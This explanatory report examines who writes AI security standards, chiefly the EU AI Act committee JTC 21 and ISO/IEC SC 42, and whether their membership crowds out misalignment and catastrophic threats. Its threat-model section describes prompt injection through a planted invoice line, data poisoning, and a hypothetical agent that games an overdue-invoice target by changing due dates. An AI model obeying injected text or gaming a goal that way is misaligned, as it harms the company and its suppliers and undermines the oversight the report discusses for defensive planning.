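# Who Writes AI Security Standards, and Whose Threats They Cover

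## How AI security standards are made and what a threat model is

AI security standards set out how organisations should protect AI systems from attack and misuse, and in some cases how to protect people from the systems. Some list requirements that an auditor can check one by one, while others are short ranked lists of dangers with advice. Industry alliances, volunteers, government agencies and committees of national delegates write them. Most are voluntary, but their contents still matter because a company that works through a standard spends its money and attention on the threats in it and may never get to the others.

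The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard narrowly, as a technical specification that a recognised standards organisation has adopted for repeated use and that nobody has to follow. Much influential AI security guidance falls outside this definition because its publishers have no legal recognition. Engineers often call it a standard anyway. That looser usage suits the subject better, so "standards body" here means any organisation that publishes agreed technical requirements or guidance, whether or not the law recognises it.

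### How a voluntary document gains force

The most formal route is through EU product law. The European Commission can ask a European standards organisation to write a harmonised standard, which gives technical detail to an EU law. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Only then do authorities presume that a product following the standard meets the corresponding parts of the law, which is called the presumption of conformity. A company may still comply in its own way, but it has to show that its way is good enough. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes this as a shift in the burden of evidence, because a company that follows the standard can point to a shared method instead of defending its own line by line. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints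 about EU institutions, that as of February 2026 it had not published a reference to any standard for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

Standards can also gain force without a statute. A buyer can write one into a tender, and suppliers who want the contract will comply. The European Parliament and Council's 2012 regulation has a separate article on the use of technical specifications in public procurement. In certification, an auditor checks a company against the standard and issues a certificate, which customers trust instead of doing their own inspection. An insurer can ask which standards an applicant follows before setting the price of a policy. Standards also gain force through habit. Trainers put a well-known list into their courses, vendors build it into testing tools, and a security team that has tested for the ten problems it names can use the list to justify testing for no others.

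### Four kinds of author

Formal standards bodies made up of national delegations include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which often publish jointly, and their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. Their members are national standards bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. A company or charity that wants to take part joins its national body, usually for a fee, and asks for a place in the delegation. Employers generally pay for their experts' time and travel. The telecommunications institute ETSI is an important exception in Europe. The European Parliament and Council describe it as a body of direct participation, which companies and other organisations can join in their own name.

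Alliances such as the Cloud Security Alliance and the Coalition for Secure AI get money and authors from member companies. They can move quickly because they don't need countries to agree. Volunteer communities are even less formal. The best known in this field is OWASP, a foundation whose volunteers publish "Top 10" lists of security risks. Anyone can contribute, and sponsors help pay the bills. Employers who let staff contribute during working hours also fund the work, though lists of sponsors don't show this. In government agencies, mainly the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), public employees write the documents and taxpayers pay. Outsiders send comments, and a new administration can change the agency's priorities.

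The groups that write these standards overlap. The same engineer may draft for an alliance and sit in a national delegation, and can carry a list of threats from one document to the next.

### Where a participant can shape the text

The formal bodies have the most elaborate procedure, so the points of influence are easiest to see there. The process begins with a mandate, which settles a good deal before drafting begins. For a harmonised standard, the Commission sets the content requirements and the deadline after consulting the standards organisations, the member states and EU-funded stakeholder groups. Only representatives of the national bodies may then accept or refuse the request. The European Parliament and Council also require these standards to be market-driven and to take account of the public interest, so some attention to commercial concerns is not by itself a sign of capture.

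ISO and IEC start from a proposal instead. Under their procedural rules (ISO/IEC, 2026), two thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve it, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must promise to provide experts. Projects with a significant effect on international trade receive the highest priority. Widening the scope later takes another two-thirds vote, and the central office cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. An advocate who raises a threat outside the agreed scope in month 20 therefore has to win that vote and persuade the committee to risk missing its deadline.

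Next comes the first draft. Whoever proposes an ISO/IEC project nominates its leader and is supposed to make every effort to supply a working draft, or at least an outline. Everyone else then reacts to a structure, vocabulary and list of threats they did not choose. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time. He described how companies submit their internal policies as raw material: "Those who already have a policy can set the frame." Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so the source is partisan, but the ISO/IEC rules on first drafts make the mechanism plausible even without his remark.

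An editor drafts the standard's text and works the committee's comments into it. Editors formally have little power, because ISO/IEC require them to follow the group's instructions and set aside national positions. But a commenter may point out a gap without proposing wording, which leaves the editor to write it. In the drafting rules that Bisconti and Galisai explain, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and only requirements help a company towards the presumption of conformity. Changing "shall" to "should" can therefore keep a threat in the document but greatly weaken the provision that addresses it. The convenor, who chairs the working group, also has influence because they judge when the group has reached consensus.

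Commenting on drafts is the most open way to influence a standard. An ISO/IEC committee draft circulates for eight weeks by default and sixteen at most, and the committee must respond to every comment, though it can reject them. An outside organisation can also have a liaison, a formal link that lets it submit text to a committee but not vote. ISO/IEC treat comments from liaison organisations the same as comments from countries. Only non-profit organisations qualify, but trade associations count as non-profit, so industry can use liaisons as well as its critics can. European drafts also go through a public enquiry, in which any interested party can comment through a national body.

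Then the countries vote. Each national body settles on one position, usually in a "mirror committee" of its own members. According to *Opplæringstrinn II*, training material from the Norwegian standards body Standard Norge, a country must give technical reasons for voting "no" and may attach comments, but not conditions, to a "yes". A delegation that likes a draft but wants to add a threat must therefore either approve the text as it stands or oppose the whole document. Norway mostly abstains where it has no national interest, no expertise or no consensus. ISO and IEC do not count abstentions, so on a subject with few specialists, the countries that employ them decide.

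Harmonised standards also undergo a legal review, which tests an annex that matches the standard's clauses to provisions of the law. The European Commission has often hired outside consultants for this work, but for the AI Act it chose its own staff, who also attend drafting meetings as non-voting observers. Their review can block a standard. The Commission ruled out ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as a way to meet the Act's quality-management duty, partly because "risk" has different meanings in the two texts. But officials compare a draft only with the law and the original request, and have no power to interfere with technical content beyond that. They can catch a missing legal requirement, but they have no grounds to send back a standard for omitting a threat that neither the law nor the request covers. Their checklist also calls for reproducible tests, which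 favours threats that a laboratory can already measure.

### What a count of seats misses

People usually judge who controls a standard by counting committee members by employer. This count is easy to understand, but it leaves out the mandate, which is set before most participants join, and the legal review, which officials carry out afterwards. It also counts the editor and a silent attendee equally. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory anonymously that about twenty people there follow the work and at most five write. That is one person's estimate for one country, but it fits most people's experience of committees.

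Employers are also hard to classify. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch, and consultants don't have to disclose publicly whose interests they represent. This affects two published counts of CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the committee writing standards for the EU AI Act, which disagree about who holds the majority. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped corporations with consultancies and found a business majority, while a survey that the European Commission cites found that "independents", civil society, academics and public authorities together were the majority. Both could be accurate if some consultants call themselves independent.

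A small organisation may also have more influence than its single seat suggests if it convenes a working group. In that same European committee, an EU-funded association for small businesses convenes the working group on risk management.

### The parts of a threat model

All of this influence ultimately affects the choice of which threats to cover. A threat model is a statement of what to protect, whom or what to protect it from, and which harms count. The thing worth protecting, such as money, data or somebody's safety, is the asset. The adversary is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, and its capability is what it can do, such as send an email, log in or rewrite the software. The model also needs to specify the harm and the people who bear it. Those people are easy to forget, but they matter a great deal for standards because a company has a direct reason to pay for protection against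 its own losses and a much weaker one to pay to protect strangers, unless a court or regulator can make it liable.

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its email and payment system so that the agent can read invoices, answer suppliers and pay bills. In any threat model for this setup, the assets are the company's money and correspondence. The rest of the model depends on where the defender expects threats to come from.

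| | Outside attacker | Malicious user | The agent itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A stranger who can email the company | An employee with a valid login | The agent, pursuing an aim nobody intended |
| Capability | Writes text that the agent will read | Gives the agent direct orders | Uses any permission the agent holds |
| Harm | Payment to a false supplier, leaked mail | Embezzlement, fraudulent mail to outsiders | Unauthorised transfers, altered or deleted records |
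| Who bears it | The company and its suppliers | The company, or whoever receives the mail | The company first, then anyone the agent's actions reach |

The outside attacker might hide a line in an invoice telling the agent that a supplier has changed banks. This is prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The company can defend against it by filtering incoming mail, keeping a fixed list of payees and confirming new bank details by telephone. A more patient attacker could attack the model itself, for instance by poisoning its training data. This is a type of adversarial machine learning attack, and defending against it requires checking where the model and its data came from.

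Mail filters do little against a dishonest employee, who is authorized to give the agent orders and does so through the proper channel. To limit this threat, the company needs separate permissions for each user, a second person's approval for large payments, and logs that record who ordered each action. If the employee uses the agent to defraud people outside the company, the company also needs a model that refuses such work and someone who watches for it.

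An agent can also cause harm when nobody attacks or misuses the system. For example, a manager might tell the agent to reduce the number of overdue invoices to zero, and the agent discovers that it can do this by changing the due dates. This is a misalignment threat, because the harm comes from an aim that the developers and users did not intend. The input was clean and the login was valid, so the controls above may never raise an alarm. A threat model that includes misalignment adds testing before deployment in situations where the agent's goal conflicts with its limits, including some where it has no sign that anyone is watching. It also adds monitoring of what the agent does even when every instruction looks innocent, records that do not depend on the agent's own account of its work, and a way to halt the agent mid-task and withdraw its credentials. When people can no longer reliably halt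 the agent and withdraw its credentials, the situation is called loss of control.

The three sets of controls overlap. A spending cap that the agent cannot change helps in every case. An engineer worried about prompt injection will already want one, since an attacker who hijacks the agent can do whatever the agent can do. A standard may therefore give some protection against misalignment without mentioning it. Other documents name misalignment in their introductions but attach no requirement to it.

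### The crowding-out claim and its rivals

Vendors already sell most of the controls against outsiders and dishonest staff. These controls address commercially salient risks, meaning risks that cost customers money or expose them to liability, and that somebody can sell a product or service to protect against. Catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or comparably large harm, for example through AI help with biological weapons, falls mostly on people who are not these vendors' customers. The crowding-out claim is that who takes part in standards bodies, or who pays, leads those bodies to omit catastrophic risks and misalignment threats from documents whose mandates would have allowed them. An omission alone does not establish this claim, because a threat can be missing for at least four reasons.

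A threat may be missing from a standard because its advocates were absent. In that case, the participant lists should contain nobody who works on the threat, and the comment files should contain no proposal to include it. If its advocates stayed away because of fees, travel costs and years of meetings, that is clearer evidence of crowding out than if they lacked interest.

A threat may also be missing from a standard because somebody proposed it and the committee rejected it. The best evidence would be a written proposal with the committee's response, or an early draft that includes the threat and a later one that omits it. The committee's stated reason needs checking, since it may be that nobody knows how to test for the threat. Bisconti and Galisai describe evaluation methods for AI as immature, which gives that reason some weight. But they also argue that standards could require scenario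 analysis of known failures such as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its developers did not intend. Thin evidence may explain why a standard sets no numerical threshold for such a failure, but it is a weaker explanation for why a standard does not mention the failure at all.

A third possibility is that the mandate excluded the threat, which readers can usually check in the text of the request or the approved scope. For example, the Commission's request for AI Act standards covers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems (the category for uses such as education and critical infrastructure). It leaves the most capable general-purpose models to a separate code of practice. Companies may have lobbied over the mandate, but that would be influence on the legislator or the Commission rather than on the group that wrote the standard.

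The same example illustrates the remaining explanation, that another document covers the threat. A cross-reference between the two documents would be good evidence for this. For the explanation to hold, the other document must also be finished, apply to the same systems and carry similar force, because a binding rule for one set of companies does little to protect the customers of another.

Only absence and rejection can count as crowding out, and only when they result from who took part or who paid. They are also the two outcomes that outsiders find hardest to document. Anyone can read mandates and published standards, though sometimes for a fee, but CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that cooperate in their work. After Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this secrecy, the European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures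 transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies for more openness. Even the Commission has limited information about who takes part. It reported that the European committee's internal platform shows no affiliation for an expert except the national body that appointed them.

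## CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the committee writing standards for the EU AI Act

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) writes the standards that could give companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC set it up in June 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. The European Commission sent them a request for standards in May 2023 and replaced it with an amended version in 2025, after the Act had become law. The original request listed ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. The Commission left out ETSI, the third European standards organisation, reportedly because it thought US and Chinese companies had come to dominate it.

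The request also affects which threats the committee can cover. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened an inquiry in September 2025, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote that the Commission had asked for standards that help minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That description doesn't specify the source of the risks. A hospital system can endanger patients' health because it pursues an unintended aim or because an attacker has hijacked it. JTC 21 could therefore address misalignment in high-risk systems without exceeding its mandate. The most capable general-purpose models fall under the code of practice instead.

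Most of the public argument about JTC 21 concerns harms such as discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. Harmonised standards used to deal with product safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire, and the AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory objects to a private committee deciding, for example, how much bias in a hiring system is acceptable. Its investigation is the best public source on who takes part in JTC 21, but it focuses on discrimination and surveillance and contains nothing on whether anyone proposed covering catastrophic risk.

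### Working groups, votes and the rule on names

JTC 21 has five working groups. Working Group 1 advises on strategy and looks for gaps and contradictions between drafts. Working Group 2 covers risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the law. Working Group 3 covers engineering topics such as datasets, bias and the robustness of neural networks, and Working Group 4 handles transparency, human oversight and accuracy. Working Group 5 is writing the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282.

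Of these subjects, human oversight is most closely related to loss of control, since an overseer needs some way to notice that a system is misbehaving and stop it. The agreed scope of that standard appeared in the November edition of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which a JTC 21 task group reviews. The scope covers requirements and guidance on transparency, logging and human oversight for AI systems in any sector. It doesn't name any threats, so the drafters could include misalignment or ignore it.

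Experts in the working groups speak for themselves and their employers. The national delegations make the strategic decisions and vote on the drafts, following positions their mirror committees have agreed. A company can therefore influence a standard both by arguing over wording in a working group and by helping to decide a country's vote in its mirror committee. The delegations meet at plenaries. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the one in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the December edition of the ETUC newsletter.

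Outsiders have trouble finding out who the participants are. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes a code of conduct that commits participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The fuller wording, in the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, applies only when someone uses information received at a meeting but not recorded in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure if the other person consents. This is close to the common rule for private discussions that lets guests repeat what they heard without saying who said it.

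That wording does not stop experts from naming their own employers, and many do so online. It also does not stop CEN and CENELEC from publishing a list of members, but they choose not to. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) defended this choice on grounds of data protection and copyright. Some participants seem to read the rule more broadly than its text requires. One, from a non-profit, told Corporate Europe Observatory that they could not discuss who was on the committee.

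### Two counts of one committee

Corporate Europe Observatory had no official list of people involved in JTC 21, so it searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages. This produced 143 names. Of these, 54 worked for corporations, 24 for consultancies, 23 in academia or think tanks, and 13 in civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory did not say who the other 29 were.

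The method has limits, most of which Corporate Europe Observatory admits. The organisation relied on what people claimed about themselves and could not confirm every membership. Some groups probably advertise their membership more than others, though the organisation saw no reason to think so. A consultant may win clients by mentioning a seat on an AI standards committee, whereas a civil servant gains little from it.

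The list is also incomplete, since the Commission counted more than 200 registered experts at the time. Even if all 143 people on it were members, a committee of 200 would have had 57 others. Depending on who they were, corporations and consultancies together could have made up between 39% and 68% of the committee.

The sample gives less support to the more specific claim that Big Tech dominates. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, in fields ranging from telecoms to medical devices. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for US corporations, and another four worked for Huawei. Together they make up roughly one in eight of the 143. Counting former employees and consultants with undisclosed clients would raise the figure, but the argument that Big Tech dominates would still depend mainly on how active its people are.

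The competing figure comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched on 14 March 2025. It covered nationality, gender and the interests that participants represent. In its 12 February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission wrote that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no breakdown or response rate, and the full results are on an internal platform.

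Thirteen months earlier, the same Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority, although it had no official statistics then. The membership may have changed before people answered the questionnaire, but it seems likelier that the questionnaire sorted them differently. The main uncertainty is what to do with consultants:

| How to count the 24 consultants | Business | Other identified groups | Not described |
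|---|---|---|---|
| With corporations | 78 (55%) | 36 (25%) | 29 (20%) |
| As independents | 54 (38%) | 60 (42%) | 29 (20%) |

Moving the consultants out of the business category lowers business's share of the same sample from 55% to 38%. This does not quite reproduce the Commission's result, because the other identified groups reach only 42%. To pass half, they would need at least 12 of the 29 people whom Corporate Europe Observatory did not describe. That is plausible, since its published categories, unlike the questionnaire's, do not include public authorities. But counting every consultant as independent is generous. A self-employed adviser might fairly choose that label, but an employee of Deloitte, which has several people on the committee, would find it harder to justify.

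So both counts could be correct. Neither source shows who pays the consultants, who writes the text or whose comments the working groups accept. They also don't record what anyone works on, and an engineer from a large AI company may know more about misalignment than a professor of consumer law.

Corporate Europe Observatory's figures for national committees are more reliable, because a few national bodies publish their members. They are arguably also more important, since these committees decide how the delegations vote. In France's committee, industry holds more than half the places, academics and researchers 18% and civil society 4%. Britain still takes part after Brexit. Over half of its committee comes from industry, with a quarter from large corporations such as Amazon, Google and Meta, and only two of its 89 members represent civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members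 come from industry, and the list includes more branches of Philips than civil society organisations.

Reclassifying a few consultants would not change the British figure for civil society much. But the data cover only three countries, and national bodies that publish their membership may differ from those that do not.

### How a company could gain more influence than its seats suggest

One way a large company might increase its influence, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees, is by having staff in several countries' delegations. An anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries raising their hands to make similar points: "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had seen an expert defend a comment by a colleague from the same company in another country's delegation.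 A convenor who hears agreement from seven countries may reasonably conclude that the working group has reached consensus.

Microsoft employees also regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Heads of delegation must present the position their national body has agreed, not their employer's. According to one JTC 21 expert, though, a skilled delegate can support a proposal without enthusiasm or ask a clarifying question at the right moment. That is believable, but it would be almost impossible to prove from minutes, even if they were public.

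Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large corporations hire consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. Meetings identify speakers only by name and country, which makes such an arrangement possible and hard to check. The published account names no client or contract, so the claim remains an allegation.

The complaint about sponsorship is weaker. Microsoft's Dublin office hosted the February 2024 plenary, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The European Commission replied that national bodies take turns as host and choose the venue, and that a university hosted the meeting after Dublin. Corporate Europe Observatory did not connect either sponsorship to a change in a draft. Hosting might gain a company some goodwill, but it does not give the company an extra vote.

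The Commission's broader defence is that technical standards need people who know how to build the products. Companies are also the main users of harmonised standards, so it seems reasonable that they help write them. At the later Copenhagen plenary, officials from the Commission's digital department blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical experts, which supports the point about expertise. But the need for expertise does not explain why an expert's employer or client should stay secret.

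The Commission also points to its own checks. Seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the requirements' level of detail and with the standards' structure, scope and fit with one another. One of their criteria is that a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee, said many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements, and this criterion gives some protection against that tendency. Even after the Commission accepts a standard, member states and the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's legal effect.

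Finally, the Commission notes that the public can comment during the public enquiry. Commenters don't have to join a national standards body, but some countries close their consultations before the European deadline. A campaigner could therefore ask in writing for a standard to address misalignment. The value of doing so depends on what happens to the comments, which CEN and CENELEC changed in October 2025.

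### Four funded organisations without a vote

EU law gives four kinds of interest a recognised place in European standard-setting, with public money to support it. Small Business Standards represents smaller companies, ANEC consumers, ECOS the environment and ETUC workers. On average, ANEC receives €1.37 million a year in EU operating grants, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. Small Business Standards receives €1.65 million in grants for specific activities. The total of about €4.2 million a year has to cover their work on all European standards, of which AI is a small part.

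None of the four organisations can vote. Corporate Europe Observatory says their funding is often insufficient, while the Commission cites its own June 2025 evaluation, which found that EU money covered most of their costs. Both could be true if the grants pay for the meetings the organisations attend but not for all those they would like to attend. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that just consolidating feedback while taking part in meetings was a full-time job. The Commission accepts that long procedures and a lack of specialist skills still hold the four back. Another non-profit participant waited nine months for access to the documents.

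They still have some influence. Small Business Standards convenes the working group on risk management, and ETUC has led the task group on inclusiveness since it began in January 2023. ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS appears mostly to monitor the work without joining the technical discussions.

These organisations could raise catastrophic risk or loss of control, but none of them exists to do so, and their members have more immediate concerns. ANEC's public webinars on the AI Act standards in late 2025, for example, covered fundamental rights and vulnerable consumers. The other non-profits at the Copenhagen plenary included Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and the 5Rights Foundation, which works on children's rights.

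SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing the risks of advanced AI, also took part, as a member of national delegations. Its presence weakens the simplest version of the crowding-out claim, that nobody concerned with these threats takes part, but doesn't show that the drafters adopted its proposals. Unlike the four, an organisation like SaferAI has no reserved place or standing grant, although a separate EU-funded scheme, StandICT.eu, pays some individual experts to take part.

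### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was failing to make the process transparent and balanced. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and improve the representation of societal interests. Anjinho opened her inquiry in September. She asked thirteen questions and requested documents, including a list of members and their employers, but the Commission had no record of the employers.

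Part of the dispute concerned a March 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justifies giving people access to them. The Commission argued that this applies only once it has published a reference to a standard in the Official Journal. Drafts, agendas and minutes have no legal effect, and in its view disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards.

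Anjinho pursued the matter in a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She noted that the court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process, and asked for a meeting to explore whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

Corporate Europe Observatory also wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that such a rule would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest but a weak one against a public register, which would exclude nobody. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's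 business model.

In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. She concluded that it had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it meaningfully reviews their standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She also made several suggestions on transparency. The announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), put these suggestions first.

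CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so they fall outside her remit, and her suggestions do not bind the Commission. Her decision is good evidence that the Commission supervises the process seriously, but it includes no finding on whether companies hold a majority or have kept any threat out of the drafts.

### The effort to finish on time

The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025. An argument over ISO/IEC 42001 set the quality-management project back by more than a year, and some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately delaying the European work because they preferred to set standards internationally. The Commission attributes the delay to a lack of experts, which is more plausible given that the committee has dozens of projects and few active authors. The two explanations could both be true, but the suspicion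 of deliberate delay depends on a motive that outsiders cannot observe.

On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise the standards programme, postponed any new project not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause lasts until the working groups have dealt with the comments on the requested standards. Any proposal for a separate standard on a threat outside the request would therefore have to wait.

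CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes further measures the boards adopted in mid-October and gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for making the standards available. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see the results for information and final comments. If the public enquiry vote is positive, CEN and CENELEC can publish a standard without the formal vote that would normally follow.

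These measures reduce two of the opportunities for influence that the Commission had cited in the committee's defence. When CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, they will address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. Someone who uses the enquiry to point out a missing threat may get it into the second edition, after companies have built their compliance programmes around the first. Using experts who are "already active" also favours people whose employers give them time for the work. These include staff of large companies, but could also include the civil society experts whom Corporate Europe Observatory's own interviewees described as very active.

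People inside the committee who were responsible for delivering the drafts objected, as did outside campaigners. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, reported in *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* that leaders of several of the standards had asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus-building process. The ETUC newsletter reported more mildly that some experts had concerns and that the chair, convenors and project leaders had prepared a plan to take them into account. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and stressed that every draft would still go to the working groups and then to a public enquiry.

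In December 2025 the ETUC newsletter reported the following state of the main drafts:

| Subject | Progress and plans in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Public enquiry open until 22 January 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Public enquiry due to start on 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Public enquiry due to start on 11 February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Public enquiry planned by February 2026 |
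| Risk management | Draft due in mid-December 2025 |
| Datasets and bias | Working drafts expected in late 2025 or early 2026 |

The Commission also committed to checking every requested standard before its public enquiry, to find legal defects earlier. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it was still concerned about the delay. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps but had no plans at that stage to write its own technical rules, though the AI Act allows this when standards are late or inadequate.

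Even the new target fell after August 2026, when most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the start of those rules to the availability of standards and other support, as part of a package of changes to digital law called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council. It would spare companies from having to comply before they knew what the standards required, but a late standard could then postpone their legal duties, which gives a company that dislikes those duties less reason to finish the standards quickly. The interviewees who suspected deliberate delay spoke before the proposal existed, so their suspicions are not evidence that any company acted on this incentive.

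The delay has already affected the committee's treatment of specific risks. In late 2025 Working Group 2 was still reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions on the risk management standard. According to the newsletter, the group had set aside contributions towards a catalogue of risks so that it could finish the standard sooner, and planned to take up the catalogue as a separate project in 2026. Such a catalogue would probably show whether the committee had considered an AI system that pursues unintended aims. The newsletter does not say which risks the contributions named or who submitted them.

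## ISO/IEC SC 42 and the dispute over what risk means

Many of JTC 21's drafts build on the work of an older international body, SC 42, which is the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology (ISO/IEC JTC 1). Corporate Europe Observatory found that in late 2024 more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 were highly similar to ISO/IEC texts. If SC 42 overlooks a threat, the European drafters may overlook it too.

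SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) gives its scope as standardisation in AI, which is broad enough to include catastrophic risk and misalignment. A national body can join as a participating member, which has to vote, or as an observer, which can attend and comment. The plan gives the number of voting countries as 40 in one place and 45 in another. Individual experts in working groups write the standards. The plan puts the number of experts at more than 800 and attendance at each plenary at about 250.

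Each participating country has one vote, which limits what a single delegation can do. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record that the United States objected to starting a ballot on four proposed projects, including one on the reliability of AI systems. The committee went ahead with all four. These decisions only led to a further ballot, but they suggest that US companies can't steer SC 42 through the US delegation alone.

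### Who leads SC 42

ISO lists Wael Diab as chair of SC 42 until the end of 2027, when he will have led it for about ten years. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) and the October 2024 resolutions name the convenors, four of whom have terms running to 2027. None of these documents gives the leaders' employers, so those in the table come from Corporate Europe Observatory and from speakers' biographies in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions*.

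| Role | Latest published holder | Country | Employer, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Wael Diab, to 2027 | United States | Huawei's research arm (January 2025) |
| Foundational standards | Marta Janczarski, to 2027 | Ireland | Microsoft (January 2025) |
| Data | David Boyd | United States | Not stated |
| Trustworthiness | David Filip, to 2027 | Ireland | Not stated |
| Use cases and applications | Nobuhiro Hosokawa, to 2027 | Japan | Not stated |
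| Computational approaches | Ning Sun | China | Not stated |
| Testing (joint group) | Adam Leon Smith, to 2027 | United Kingdom | Not stated |
| Functional safety (joint group) | Riccardo Mariani | Italy | NVIDIA (mid-2024) |

More than three of the leaders probably come from companies. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that many convenors were corporate representatives, including employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA. Part of that description may have been out of date. Fumihiro Maruyama, who convened the use cases group until the end of 2024, had worked for Fujitsu, but his workshop biography listed his affiliation as a Japanese national research institute.

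Editors are just as hard to classify. At its October 2024 plenary, SC 42 reappointed editors for 27 projects and listed their countries, twelve in all, but not their employers. Corporate Europe Observatory found editors' names for only seven of the international standards relevant to JTC 21. Six of the seven editors were corporate representatives, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. The sample is small but includes important subjects. Peter Deussen, Germany's nominee, has edited SC 42's standards on AI risk management and on assessing an AI system's impact. His slides for a talk in Cyprus, *SC 42* (Deussen, 2022), list a Microsoft email address.

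Janczarski's career shows how little one country label or employer can reveal. Corporate Europe Observatory describes her as the Microsoft employee who edited ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for managing AI. RegHorizon's *Marta Janczarski*, a profile from around the time of her election as editor, calls her a Canadian expert who had advised on behalf of Canada's standards body. Neither source says when she joined Microsoft, so it is unclear how much of the standard she edited while working there. She now convenes a working group as an Irish nominee.

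Outside organisations can follow the work through liaisons. ISO lists 28 liaison organisations, including Consumers International, the Partnership on AI and two of the four groups with a reserved place in European standard-setting, ETUC and Small Business Standards. None of the 28 works mainly on catastrophic risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large AI developers founded to work on safety, introduced itself at one of SC 42's public workshops but is not on the list. There is no sign that it applied and was refused.

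### A survey from 2004

The best figures on who takes part in ISO committees are more than twenty years old. *Who Develops ISO Standards?* (Morikawa and Morrison, 2004) used attendance lists to classify 2,560 participants at six plenaries of ISO's environmental management committee between 1997 and 2003. Industry made up 32%, standards organisations 21%, consultants and certifiers about 18%, government 10%, researchers 9% and non-governmental organisations 3%.

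Morikawa and Morrison concluded that industry did not dominate. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the same survey as evidence of industry's strength, because industry and consultants together made up half of the participants. As with the two counts of JTC 21, the answer depends on whether one counts consultants as industry. Morikawa and Morrison had a good reason to count them separately, because consultants and certifiers earn their living from standards. A consultant who sells help with a standard has less reason to mind its length than a company that has to follow it.

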